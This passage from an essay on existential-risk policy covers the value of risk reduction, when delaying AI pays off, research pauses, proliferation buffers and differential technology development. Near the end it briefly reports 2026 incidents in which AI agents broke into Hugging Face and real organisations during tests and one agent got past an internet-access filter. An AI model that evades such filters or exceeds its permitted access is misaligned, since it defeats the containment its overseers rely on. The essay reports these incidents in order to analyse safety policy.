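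| Annual risk | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 13% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5% for ten years, then 1% again | 38% | 14% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5%, constant | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% at first, falling by a hundredth of itself each year | 53% | 42% | 37% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth of itself each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Halving a 1% annual risk for ten years adds about two percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. Halving it permanently adds 24 points, but only doubles the time that humanity can expect to last. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each year, all future annual risks (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on) add up to 10%. Most of the danger then comes in the first few decades, and if humanity survives those, it will probably survive indefinitely.

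A continuing decline in the risk therefore matters more than a single cut, if the decline is fast enough or the period is long enough. If the risk falls by only 1% each year, a single permanent halving gives a better chance of survival for the first 160 years.

### What one safer century is worth

These figures suggest that work on this century's risk alone may achieve less than it seems to. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, makes the point precisely, with a model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

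v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries unchanged. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. People who survive it get this century, worth v, and also the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r. The value of the action is the extra chance of survival times what survival is worth:

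fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is high, removing that fraction raises the chance of survival more, but the expected future is shorter. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century's value.

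Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, and far more valuable than, for instance, reducing poverty. He does not show that a temporary cut is worthless, since one hundredth of everything good in a century of human life is an enormous benefit by the standards of ordinary policy. He also accepts that benefits to people alive today may justify some efforts. A temporary cut can pass the test, but the model does not justify unlimited sacrifices to achieve it.

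An action is worth much more if its effect lasts longer. One that removes the fraction f of the risk in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, removing nine tenths of the risk is worth 0.9 centuries if the effect lasts one century and 45 centuries if it lasts forever. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could reduce risks in the very distant future.

The result also changes if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a much lower level, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries instead of a tenth of one. (The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160, but his formula and table both give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value drops back to a tenth of a century, because humanity is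 very unlikely to reach the safe period anyway.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall and finds them weak. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk many times over. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but not obviously from a hostile AI or an engineered pandemic. The argument he thinks is best is that as a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and survival matters more, so it should spend more on safety. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, this drives the risk towards zero if society allocates its resources optimally. Thorstad replies that it probably won't, because safety benefits every country and each would rather let others pay for it. He doesn't examine a fourth argument, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, and this is a considerable gap for anyone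 applying his conclusion to AI.

We also don't need to be confident that safety is coming. Someone who gives the two-century scenario a one in ten chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the same cut at about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as under constant risk alone. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar argument, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. This seems to be the best answer to Thorstad, though it depends on the dangerous period being short.

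### Lasting safety

Ord's own goal is what he calls existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Aird explains in *What is existential security* that the annual risk must either keep falling indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable, but it does not have to be zero.

Strictly, neither condition is enough for permanent safety. A constant risk, however low, eventually leads to catastrophe, so the second condition gives security only for a limited period. A falling risk may fall too slowly. If it is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, the chance of survival is 50% after a hundred years, 9% after a thousand and 1% after ten thousand. For humanity to have a chance of surviving forever, the annual risks must shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite.

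If AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, a lasting fall in the risk would depend on the people, institutions or other AI systems that control it. They would have to keep it away from anyone who would use it to cause a catastrophe, want a good future, and stay in control without being overthrown or becoming corrupt. They would also need to know how to make the AI do what they intend, which is the main condition that technical AI safety research addresses. It would help if society could recover from their mistakes.

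The list is demanding, and parts of it are alarming. A group that keeps a powerful technology to itself and can never be removed would be a permanent tyranny if its intentions were bad. A plan that made extinction less likely by giving such a group power might still fail the test. The problem is not limited to AI, because any technology that makes destruction easy requires lasting control of some kind. A less ambitious action may be worth taking just because it gets society safely to the next danger with more time to prepare.

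### Hard cases

A ban that moves research abroad can still lower the total risk, depending on how much of the research moves and how dangerous it becomes. Suppose that 30% of the research resumes in other countries, where each project is twice as dangerous. The world then faces 60% of the original risk, so the ban has helped. If 60% of the research moves instead, the risk is 20% higher than before. Distance offers little protection if the research involves a pathogen that can cross the world in a week. But a ban doesn't necessarily move all the research abroad. In the earlier example of nuclear power, American rules seem to have slowed reactor research worldwide.

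A safety device can make people take more risks, which psychologists call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with seat belts drive more aggressively and so lose at least part of the protection. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites his argument and a 2004 study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and proposed that people have a target level of risk and return to it whenever a device makes them safer.

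The evidence is mixed on whether Wilde is right about every device. If he were, none would pass the test unless it also changed the target. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a review by James Hedlund in 2000 found risk compensation in some settings and none in others. Compensation depends on whether people notice the measure, whether they think it affects them, whether they have a motive to behave differently, and how much control they have. A measure can still work if people compensate only partially. A seat belt that halves the chance of dying in a crash still saves drivers' lives as long as the number of crashes less than doubles, though the total deaths must also include the pedestrians whom bolder drivers hit.

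Hedlund's four factors suggest that risk compensation in AI is more likely to come from the company that builds a model than from its users. Most users will never notice a safeguard inside a model. The company that built the safeguard knows about it, probably believes it works, has a commercial reason to release a more powerful model, and controls the release date.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, develop a more radical worry. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so anyone who gives it to her exchanges a few broken bones for a probable death. The three philosophers argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk:

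1. AI will certainly fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to go.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. One reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because fallible people have to carry out the measures and because near-perfect safety takes far more precision than destruction does. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead.

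The argument still holds if its first premise is weakened somewhat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI without a safeguard soon fails and kills 10,000 people. With the safeguard, it has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing later and killing a million. The safeguard raises expected deaths from 10,000 to 100,000.

However, this covers only the first failure. If developers carry on after the early disaster, as they well might, the later one may still come, and leaving out the safeguard will only have added 10,000 deaths. The argument works only if the early failure makes developers stop or teaches people enough to prevent a worse one. It is a good reason to ask what a safeguard will encourage developers to build next, but it only weakly supports leaving the safeguard out unless there is evidence that a disaster would make them stop.

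Monitoring has no direct effect unless somebody acts on it, however good the instruments are. Its direct benefit is roughly the chance of noticing a danger, times the chance that somebody responds, times the harm that the response prevents. Monitoring that nobody acts on may still deter people who don't know that nobody will respond, but it may also do harm by reassuring a government that would otherwise have taken precautions.

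Insurance that only shifts the loss, like the software company's policy against lawsuits, leaves the victims no safer. Insurance can reduce hardship by spreading a financial loss over many policyholders, so that each bears only a small part. It can also prevent harm if the insurer charges less to companies that repair their software, but it can make an insured company more careless.

### Foresight and outcome

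The last hard case is a reasonable precaution that fails. A town builds a flood wall with a 95% chance of holding back the next great flood, and the flood goes over the top. A neighbouring town builds nothing, and the river happens to stay low. A town council can only choose between actions, using the evidence it has, so judging the towns by outcomes would wrongly count the first town's wall as a waste of money and the second town's inaction as a wise saving.

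Whether an action addressed a risk should therefore depend on the evidence available beforehand. That includes evidence a careful person would have looked for, because otherwise people could pass the test by staying ignorant. Sincerity is not enough to pass, and Wiener likewise calls good intentions "necessary but not sufficient" for successful regulation.

One of his medical examples shows how the verdict can change. In the 1840s doctors typically did not wash their hands before delivering babies, and many new mothers died of infections. In 1843 the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes published evidence that these infections were contagious. The profession was hostile to it, and decades passed before bacteriologists proved him right. Unwashed hands were as dangerous before 1843 as after, but a doctor who ignored Holmes had much less excuse than one who practised before he published.

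Outcomes still matter as evidence for the next decision. Once regulators knew that airbags were killing children, they could no longer defend the old design by saying it had seemed reasonable when they approved it.

For rare catastrophes, though, outcomes are very weak evidence of whether a safeguard works. If the annual risk is 1%, there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without a disaster. If a safeguard has halved the risk to 0.5%, the chance is 95%. Ten years without a disaster are almost as likely without the safeguard as with it, so a government has to look instead at earlier steps in the chain, such as how many hospitals have repaired the flaw and how long the repairs took.

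## Delay, and when bought time counts

Delaying a dangerous technology makes a catastrophe less likely only if somebody uses the time to prepare. If a government holds the technology back for ten years and nobody prepares, people face the same danger ten years later, and they are exposed to every other danger in the meantime. The extra years are still worth something to the people who live through them.

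### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives the example of asteroids. One of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another. People incur it once, and it need not grow if the transition takes longer. Advanced AI is perhaps the clearest case, if the main danger lies in introducing the first systems that people might be unable to control.

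The best response to a state risk is usually to get out of the dangerous condition quickly. No such general rule exists for a transition risk, because the best time to make the transition may be now or in thirty years, depending on how fast preparation makes it safer. Most real decisions involve both kinds of risk, because people who postpone a transition have to live with some state risk until they make it.

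### How long to wait

A simple model shows how to weigh one against the other. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a society will introduce a powerful technology once, that failure would be an existential catastrophe, and that success would end all the other existential risks too. If the society went ahead today, it would fail with a probability of 20%. Preparation lowers this by roughly a tenth each year, so after t years the probability of failure is

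p(t) = 0.2 · e^(−t/10).

Meanwhile, other dangers carry an annual risk h of destroying the society. Its chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

e^(−ht) · (1 − p(t)).

The first factor shrinks as the society waits and the second grows. A short further wait lowers the first at the proportional rate h and raises the second at the rate −p′/(1 − p), where −p′ is the speed at which the probability of failure is falling. Waiting therefore pays as long as

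−p′/(1 − p) > h.

At the start, the probability of failure is falling by two percentage points a year and the chance of success is 80%, so the ratio of the two is 0.02/0.8, or 2.5% a year. The society should go ahead at once if the annual risk from other dangers, h, is greater than that. Otherwise, it should wait until the ratio has fallen to h.

| Annual risk from other dangers (h) | Best wait | Probability of failure by then | Chance of surviving both |
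|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 14 years | 5% | 89% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2% | 1.8 years | 17% | 80.3% |
| 2.5% or more | none | 20% | 80% or less of those who wait; 80% for those who go at once |

When the other dangers are small, waiting raises the chance of survival from 80% to 96%. When those dangers pose a 2% risk each year, even a perfectly timed wait adds less than half a percentage point. If the society waits thirty years without preparing, its chance of survival falls to 78% even at the lowest h in the table.

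Slow preparation can make the best wait longer or shorter. If the society prepares at half the speed, it should wait 46 years when h is 0.1%, because it still has a lot to gain and little to fear. When h is 2%, it should not wait at all.

Nobody knows h, but natural dangers such as asteroids contribute almost nothing to it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural events carry an annual extinction risk below 1 in 870,000. If there were no other dangers, the best wait in the model would be about 98 years. Any case for hurrying therefore has to rest on dangers that people have created, such as engineered pandemics.

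The other dangers we face while delaying AI may be larger than they seem. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, includes an objection by Kenzi Amodei. We see no sign of other civilisations, so something may stop most of them from spreading through space. Hostile AI is probably not the cause, because it would likely spread visibly too. This makes it more likely that some other danger strikes first. The argument is ingenious but a weak reason to hurry, since life may be very unlikely to start.

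A single government may also use a different h from the one that suits humanity. If it fears that a rival will destroy it, it may put its own annual risk at 1% when humanity's is 0.1%. It would then go ahead after 8 years with a 9% chance of failure, though everyone else would be better off if it waited another 22 years.

### When faster progress is safer

In the model, preparation continues whatever happens to technology in general. But safety may depend on better technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a pure state risk, in which the annual risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology adds its annual risk, multiplied by the time spent at that level, to the total. Passing through every level twice as fast therefore halves the total risk.

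Slowing all technology down therefore cannot help in this case. If advanced technology eventually makes the world safe enough for the total risk to be finite, faster progress gets humanity there sooner. If it does not, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. In one of their simulations, with an annual risk of 0.1% and a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Their model also includes the effect of wealth on safety that Thorstad considered, so growth leads to strict regulation sooner.

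The effect of delay on transition risks is less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the annual risk grow with the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology is like an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, and running the same experiments faster doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is greater than 1, crowding the experiments together makes them more dangerous, so haste raises the total. If ζ is less than 1, haste lowers it. These results leave out changes in regulation, which can make faster progress safer in more cases. For any positive ζ, the safest course is to stop permanently before the dangerous experiments, if that is possible.

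They also give a counterexample to their own optimism. Suppose that protective measures improve over time and that faster technology doesn't speed them up. The annual risk at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive forever. But if A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

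Much of the disagreement over delay is about whether safety work needs calendar time or better technology. Governments need calendar time to negotiate a treaty or train inspectors, but researchers who want to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour need the system, or something like it.

In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against slowing everything, though its strongest form assumes that governments regulate well. It applies much less to slowing one dangerous branch of technology while vaccines and disease monitoring keep improving.

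### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

Bostrom has since argued, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that delay is worth most at the last moment. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. Even if building superintelligence had a 97% chance of killing everyone, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the current 40.

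That comparison is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows a wait, his model has nearly the same form as the one above, but the yearly loss from waiting is ordinary mortality, 2.5%. With the invented figures (a 20% risk that falls by about a tenth a year), his formula gives a best delay of about three and a half months. The earlier model gave thirty years when h was 0.1%. Both answers use the same beliefs about AI, but they differ because Bostrom counts a death from cancer during the wait as a loss, even though it does not bring humanity closer to extinction.

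The delays he finds best are mostly under ten years. They are longer only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate, fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slowly to make the launch safe soon. People who are old or ill should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and well.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the people whose interests Bostrom's model is supposed to serve. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside. This is a large omission for anyone who cares about future generations, and it means the paper's short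 delays cannot stand as a general recommendation, which Bostrom does not claim they are.

Bostrom's account of when to pause is more widely useful, because it does not depend on whose interests count. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers have to work with weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months after that, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once the system exists but before full deployment. In some of them, it is also best to hurry beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

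If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, a launch date that depends on their results is better than a fixed one. In a further model, developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that this only works if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

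Relying on a late pause is difficult for two reasons. First, somebody has to stop just when the rewards of continuing are greatest. A leading company can pause alone only until its rivals catch up, and Bostrom estimates that present leads are only a few months. A pause of a year or more would need an agreement. Second, the researchers must be able to contain the system while they study it. If it can escape from a test, the period he expects to be the most productive is also dangerous.

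### What accumulates during a pause

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security might move the work into secret military programmes. The objection most relevant to the use of time is that chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are stopped. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated hardware and knowledge, called an overhang, at once.

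Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a pause AI would become useful for studying the dangers of advanced systems in year 2 and dangerous in year 6. Governments stop large training runs from year 1 to year 7. Developers then catch up quickly, reaching the useful level in the middle of year 7 and the dangerous level at the start of year 8. The pause delays the danger by two years, but it shortens the time researchers have with useful systems before the danger arrives from four years to about six months. If Bostrom is right, that period is the best time for safety work.

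This objection is weak against a short pause but strong against a long one that restricts only large training runs. At the rates Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 to 8 in six months. Even at the slowest of these rates, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years.

Supporters of a long pause can reply that it should also restrict chips and research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty does. They can add that chips and algorithms would advance more slowly during a long halt anyway, as AI Impacts argues. After the pause, governments could raise the limit on training runs in small steps, which would give researchers time at each level, but only if the agreement stayed in force after the pause ended.

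Someone who opposes a pause because hardware would accumulate and create an overhang has some reason to support limits on the hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom concluded in his 2014 book that hardware progress is probably bad on balance. More hardware lets developers build powerful AI by brute force with less understanding of it, and helps small projects that may care less about safety.

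### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists provided the best-known example of a pause that came with work to be done during it. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and the scientists worried that altered bacteria could spread from a laboratory worker to other people.

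The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee during the pause to assess the hazards and draft guidelines, and it called for an international meeting. About 140 people attended that meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and that scientists should continue to put off the most dangerous experiments. They also wanted bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss led the development of a strain for this purpose. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

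The voluntary stop lasted about seven months, and scientists appear to have respected it. Nobody can show that it prevented a disaster, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years as evidence grew that the experiments were less dangerous than many had feared. Given what was known in 1974, the pause was still a sensible use of time. Scientists could not yet say which experiments were dangerous, a few months were enough to agree on precautions, and they lost little by waiting.

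It was also much easier than a pause in AI would be. The field was small and mostly publicly funded, and no industry was selling the product. Companies that compete for customers would lose far more from a seven-month pause.

### Delaying the spread of a capability

A delay can also come after the invention, between when the first developer has a dangerous capability and when everyone else does. The policy researcher Helen Toner explains why this kind of delay is usually short in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to indefinitely deny terrorists AI that could help them kill large numbers of people. They would do this by tracking advanced chips, protecting the models' trained parameters and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that the threat is real but thinks indefinite denial is the wrong goal.

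Toner's argument depends on what a policy targets. A frontier target is the most advanced AI at any given time. Training it takes more and more computing, so only a few organisations can do it and a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack the US power grid. The first system with that ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

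Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Preventing terrorists from ever getting a fixed AI capability would be similar. Limiting the number of countries that can train the most advanced models is a different problem, and Toner thinks controls on chip exports are more realistic for that purpose.

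Toner proposes treating the time between first knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, which society can use to prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, which delays its end, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, which moves its start earlier. One way to forecast them is to run trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. When Toner wrote, OpenAI was already reporting that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, so she concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun.

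Recent measurements suggest that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon catch up with the best models overall. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the lag at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Both lags are much shorter than the couple of years in Toner's example, though hers was about the cost of computing.

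Defenders' buffer runs from the first warning of a capability until attackers can get it, while the lag is only the time open-weight models take to match the first system that has it. If evaluators see a capability coming six months before the first system has it, and open-weight models follow four months after that, defenders have ten months. If someone steals the first model as soon as it exists, defenders could have only six. The lag may also differ between capabilities, so an average over many tests is an uncertain guide to any one capability.

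Anthropic tried to use such a gap with Project Glasswing. It gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. The flaw-finding system in the earlier examples is therefore no longer hypothetical.

For a project like this, the number of flaws the model finds is a poor measure of success. A flaw that nobody repairs is as dangerous as before, and perhaps more so if the report leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model finds 1,000 serious flaws at once and programmers can repair 100 a month. After four months 600 are left, and after seven months 300. If the programmers worked twice as fast, only 200 would be left after four months, so doubling the speed of repair would help more than three extra months of restricted access. Hospitals and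 power companies also have to install the repairs, which can take longer than writing them.

Toner does not claim that using the buffer will always be enough. Several new threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument is also limited to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, so her argument gives no reason to let the first developer go ahead with such systems.

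### What the pauses of 2026 were for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI later stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Reuters reported that the company had also paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). So at least some of the delay was for improving security.

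An earlier two-week pause was not enough. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, which it said would last until it was confident it had added the necessary safeguards. This is better than a fixed two weeks because the pause ends when the work is done. But OpenAI decides when that is, and it loses money every day it waits.

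Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents are evidence against the assumption that developers can safely study a dangerous system once they have it.

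None of these pauses was long enough for general progress in safety research to reduce the risk much. At the rate in the waiting model, two weeks would lower a 20% probability of failure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The pauses may still have been worthwhile if engineers used them to fix specific weaknesses. A test of those fixes is whether the same kind of escape happens again.

Two proposals from 2026 would slow the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which do not delay development themselves but could improve the use of any time that a slowdown gains.

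Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, so that the world is ready when it comes. The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. At the invented rate in the waiting model, fourteen years of preparation would cut a 20% probability of failure to about 5%. Governments would have to enforce a delay that long because it would far outlast any one company's lead. They would also have to limit chips and algorithms to avoid a large overhang at the end.

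## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to arrive as early as possible and biological weapons as late as possible.

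Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg developed the idea in a 2022 working paper. They define it more broadly, as using "risk-reducing interactions between technologies" by affecting when each one arrives. This includes solar power, which makes coal plants less attractive to build but doesn't protect anyone from them. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), takes its title from their new name for the approach.

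The danger depends on how long a dangerous technology exists before there is a defence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology arrives in year 10 and a complete defence in year 15, and that each year in between carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 10%. If researchers finish the defence three years sooner, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 4%. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years has the same effect. Speeding up both by three years does not change the risk, and Bostrom accordingly considers developments neutral for security in most cases if they help attack and defence equally.

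### Why people can influence the order

Even if the completion conjecture is right and every important technology arrives eventually, the order can often vary. Some technologies require others, as telescopes require clear glass. But Sandberg points out that many develop slowly and independently of each other, so their order depends on who happened to work on what. Others appear only once somebody takes an interest, which can take a long time, as it did with semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas, provided that the colonists had shared them.

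Starting a useful project is also easier than stopping a dangerous one. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each build something harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 88%. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and Sandberg notes that the same effect is beneficial when the project is good. If 20 funders each have only an independent 10% chance of recognising a valuable defence, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 88%. The effect also makes it more likely that someone will fund a project that looks protective but is harmful.

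The best order is sometimes hard to work out. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, whose worst form would be tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment. A superintelligence could help design defences against such machines, but the machines would do little to make superintelligence safer. As an invented example, superintelligence might carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and nanotechnology a 10% risk if it comes first but only 2% if a superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both would then be 78% with superintelligence first and 72% with nanotechnology first. However, if developing nanotechnology first gave researchers enough extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance of surviving both in that order would rise to 81%, and nanotechnology should come first.

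### Locks on weapons and new kinds of encryption

Sandberg divides protective technologies by how they reduce the risk. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. For example, from the 1960s the United States fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from using the weapon. The armed forces resented the locks and were slow to adopt them, and Sandberg cites a claim that they may have deliberately set some codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features added late often end up useless.

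A defensive technology reduces the harm a dangerous one can do without restricting the dangerous one itself. For example, a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, medical records and state secrets. Cryptographers have therefore designed new methods that should withstand such a machine, and the US standards agency published the first official versions in August 2024, before anyone had built one.

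Even so, the defence may be late. An eavesdropper can record a message today and decrypt it when the computer arrives. If organisations need m years to replace their old encryption, the last poorly protected message goes out in year m. If it has to stay secret for another s years, the replacement is in time only when

m + s ≤ q,

where q is the number of years until the quantum computer exists. This rule comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca. A hospital that needs 10 years to change its systems, and has to keep records private for 30, needs 40 years' warning. A bank that changes at the same speed, but whose messages lose their value after a year, needs 11.

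### The substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

A substitute technology provides the same benefit as a dangerous one with less risk. The best-known case is the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. CFCs had themselves made refrigerators safer when they went on sale around 1930, because earlier models used gases that could poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

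When the world agreed to ban CFCs, industry had substitutes ready for spray cans but not for refrigerators, so the common explanation that it already had something else to sell is only partly true. Spray can manufacturers could use cheap gases such as butane, or a simple pump, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes for CFC refrigerants in the late 1970s but cut the work back around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the candidates cost more than CFCs. It resumed in 1986, after British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

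When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, no company was producing HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, on a commercial scale. Some Europeans nevertheless suspected DuPont of having a finished substitute in reserve. The protocol required only that rich countries halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but it gave companies a reason to invest, and the first commercial HFC-134a plants opened around 1990. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them change.

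The substitutes for sprays made the first national bans cheap. The partial limit of 1987 then created a market for the other substitutes, which made a complete halt affordable. HFCs, the new chemicals, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them as well.

The ozone case suggests that substitutes can work, but it is not a good model for every danger. Bostrom observes that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, whereas a single breach could be fatal with self-copying machines. A substitute also has to give people what they wanted from the original. Somebody who buys a refrigerator wants cold food and does not need CFCs. A hospital might be content with a limited AI tool for reading scans instead of a more autonomous system. But a general who wants AI that is better than the enemy's cannot accept a weaker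 system. Sandberg expects differential development to fail in such contests, where one side gains only what the other loses.

### Defensive acceleration

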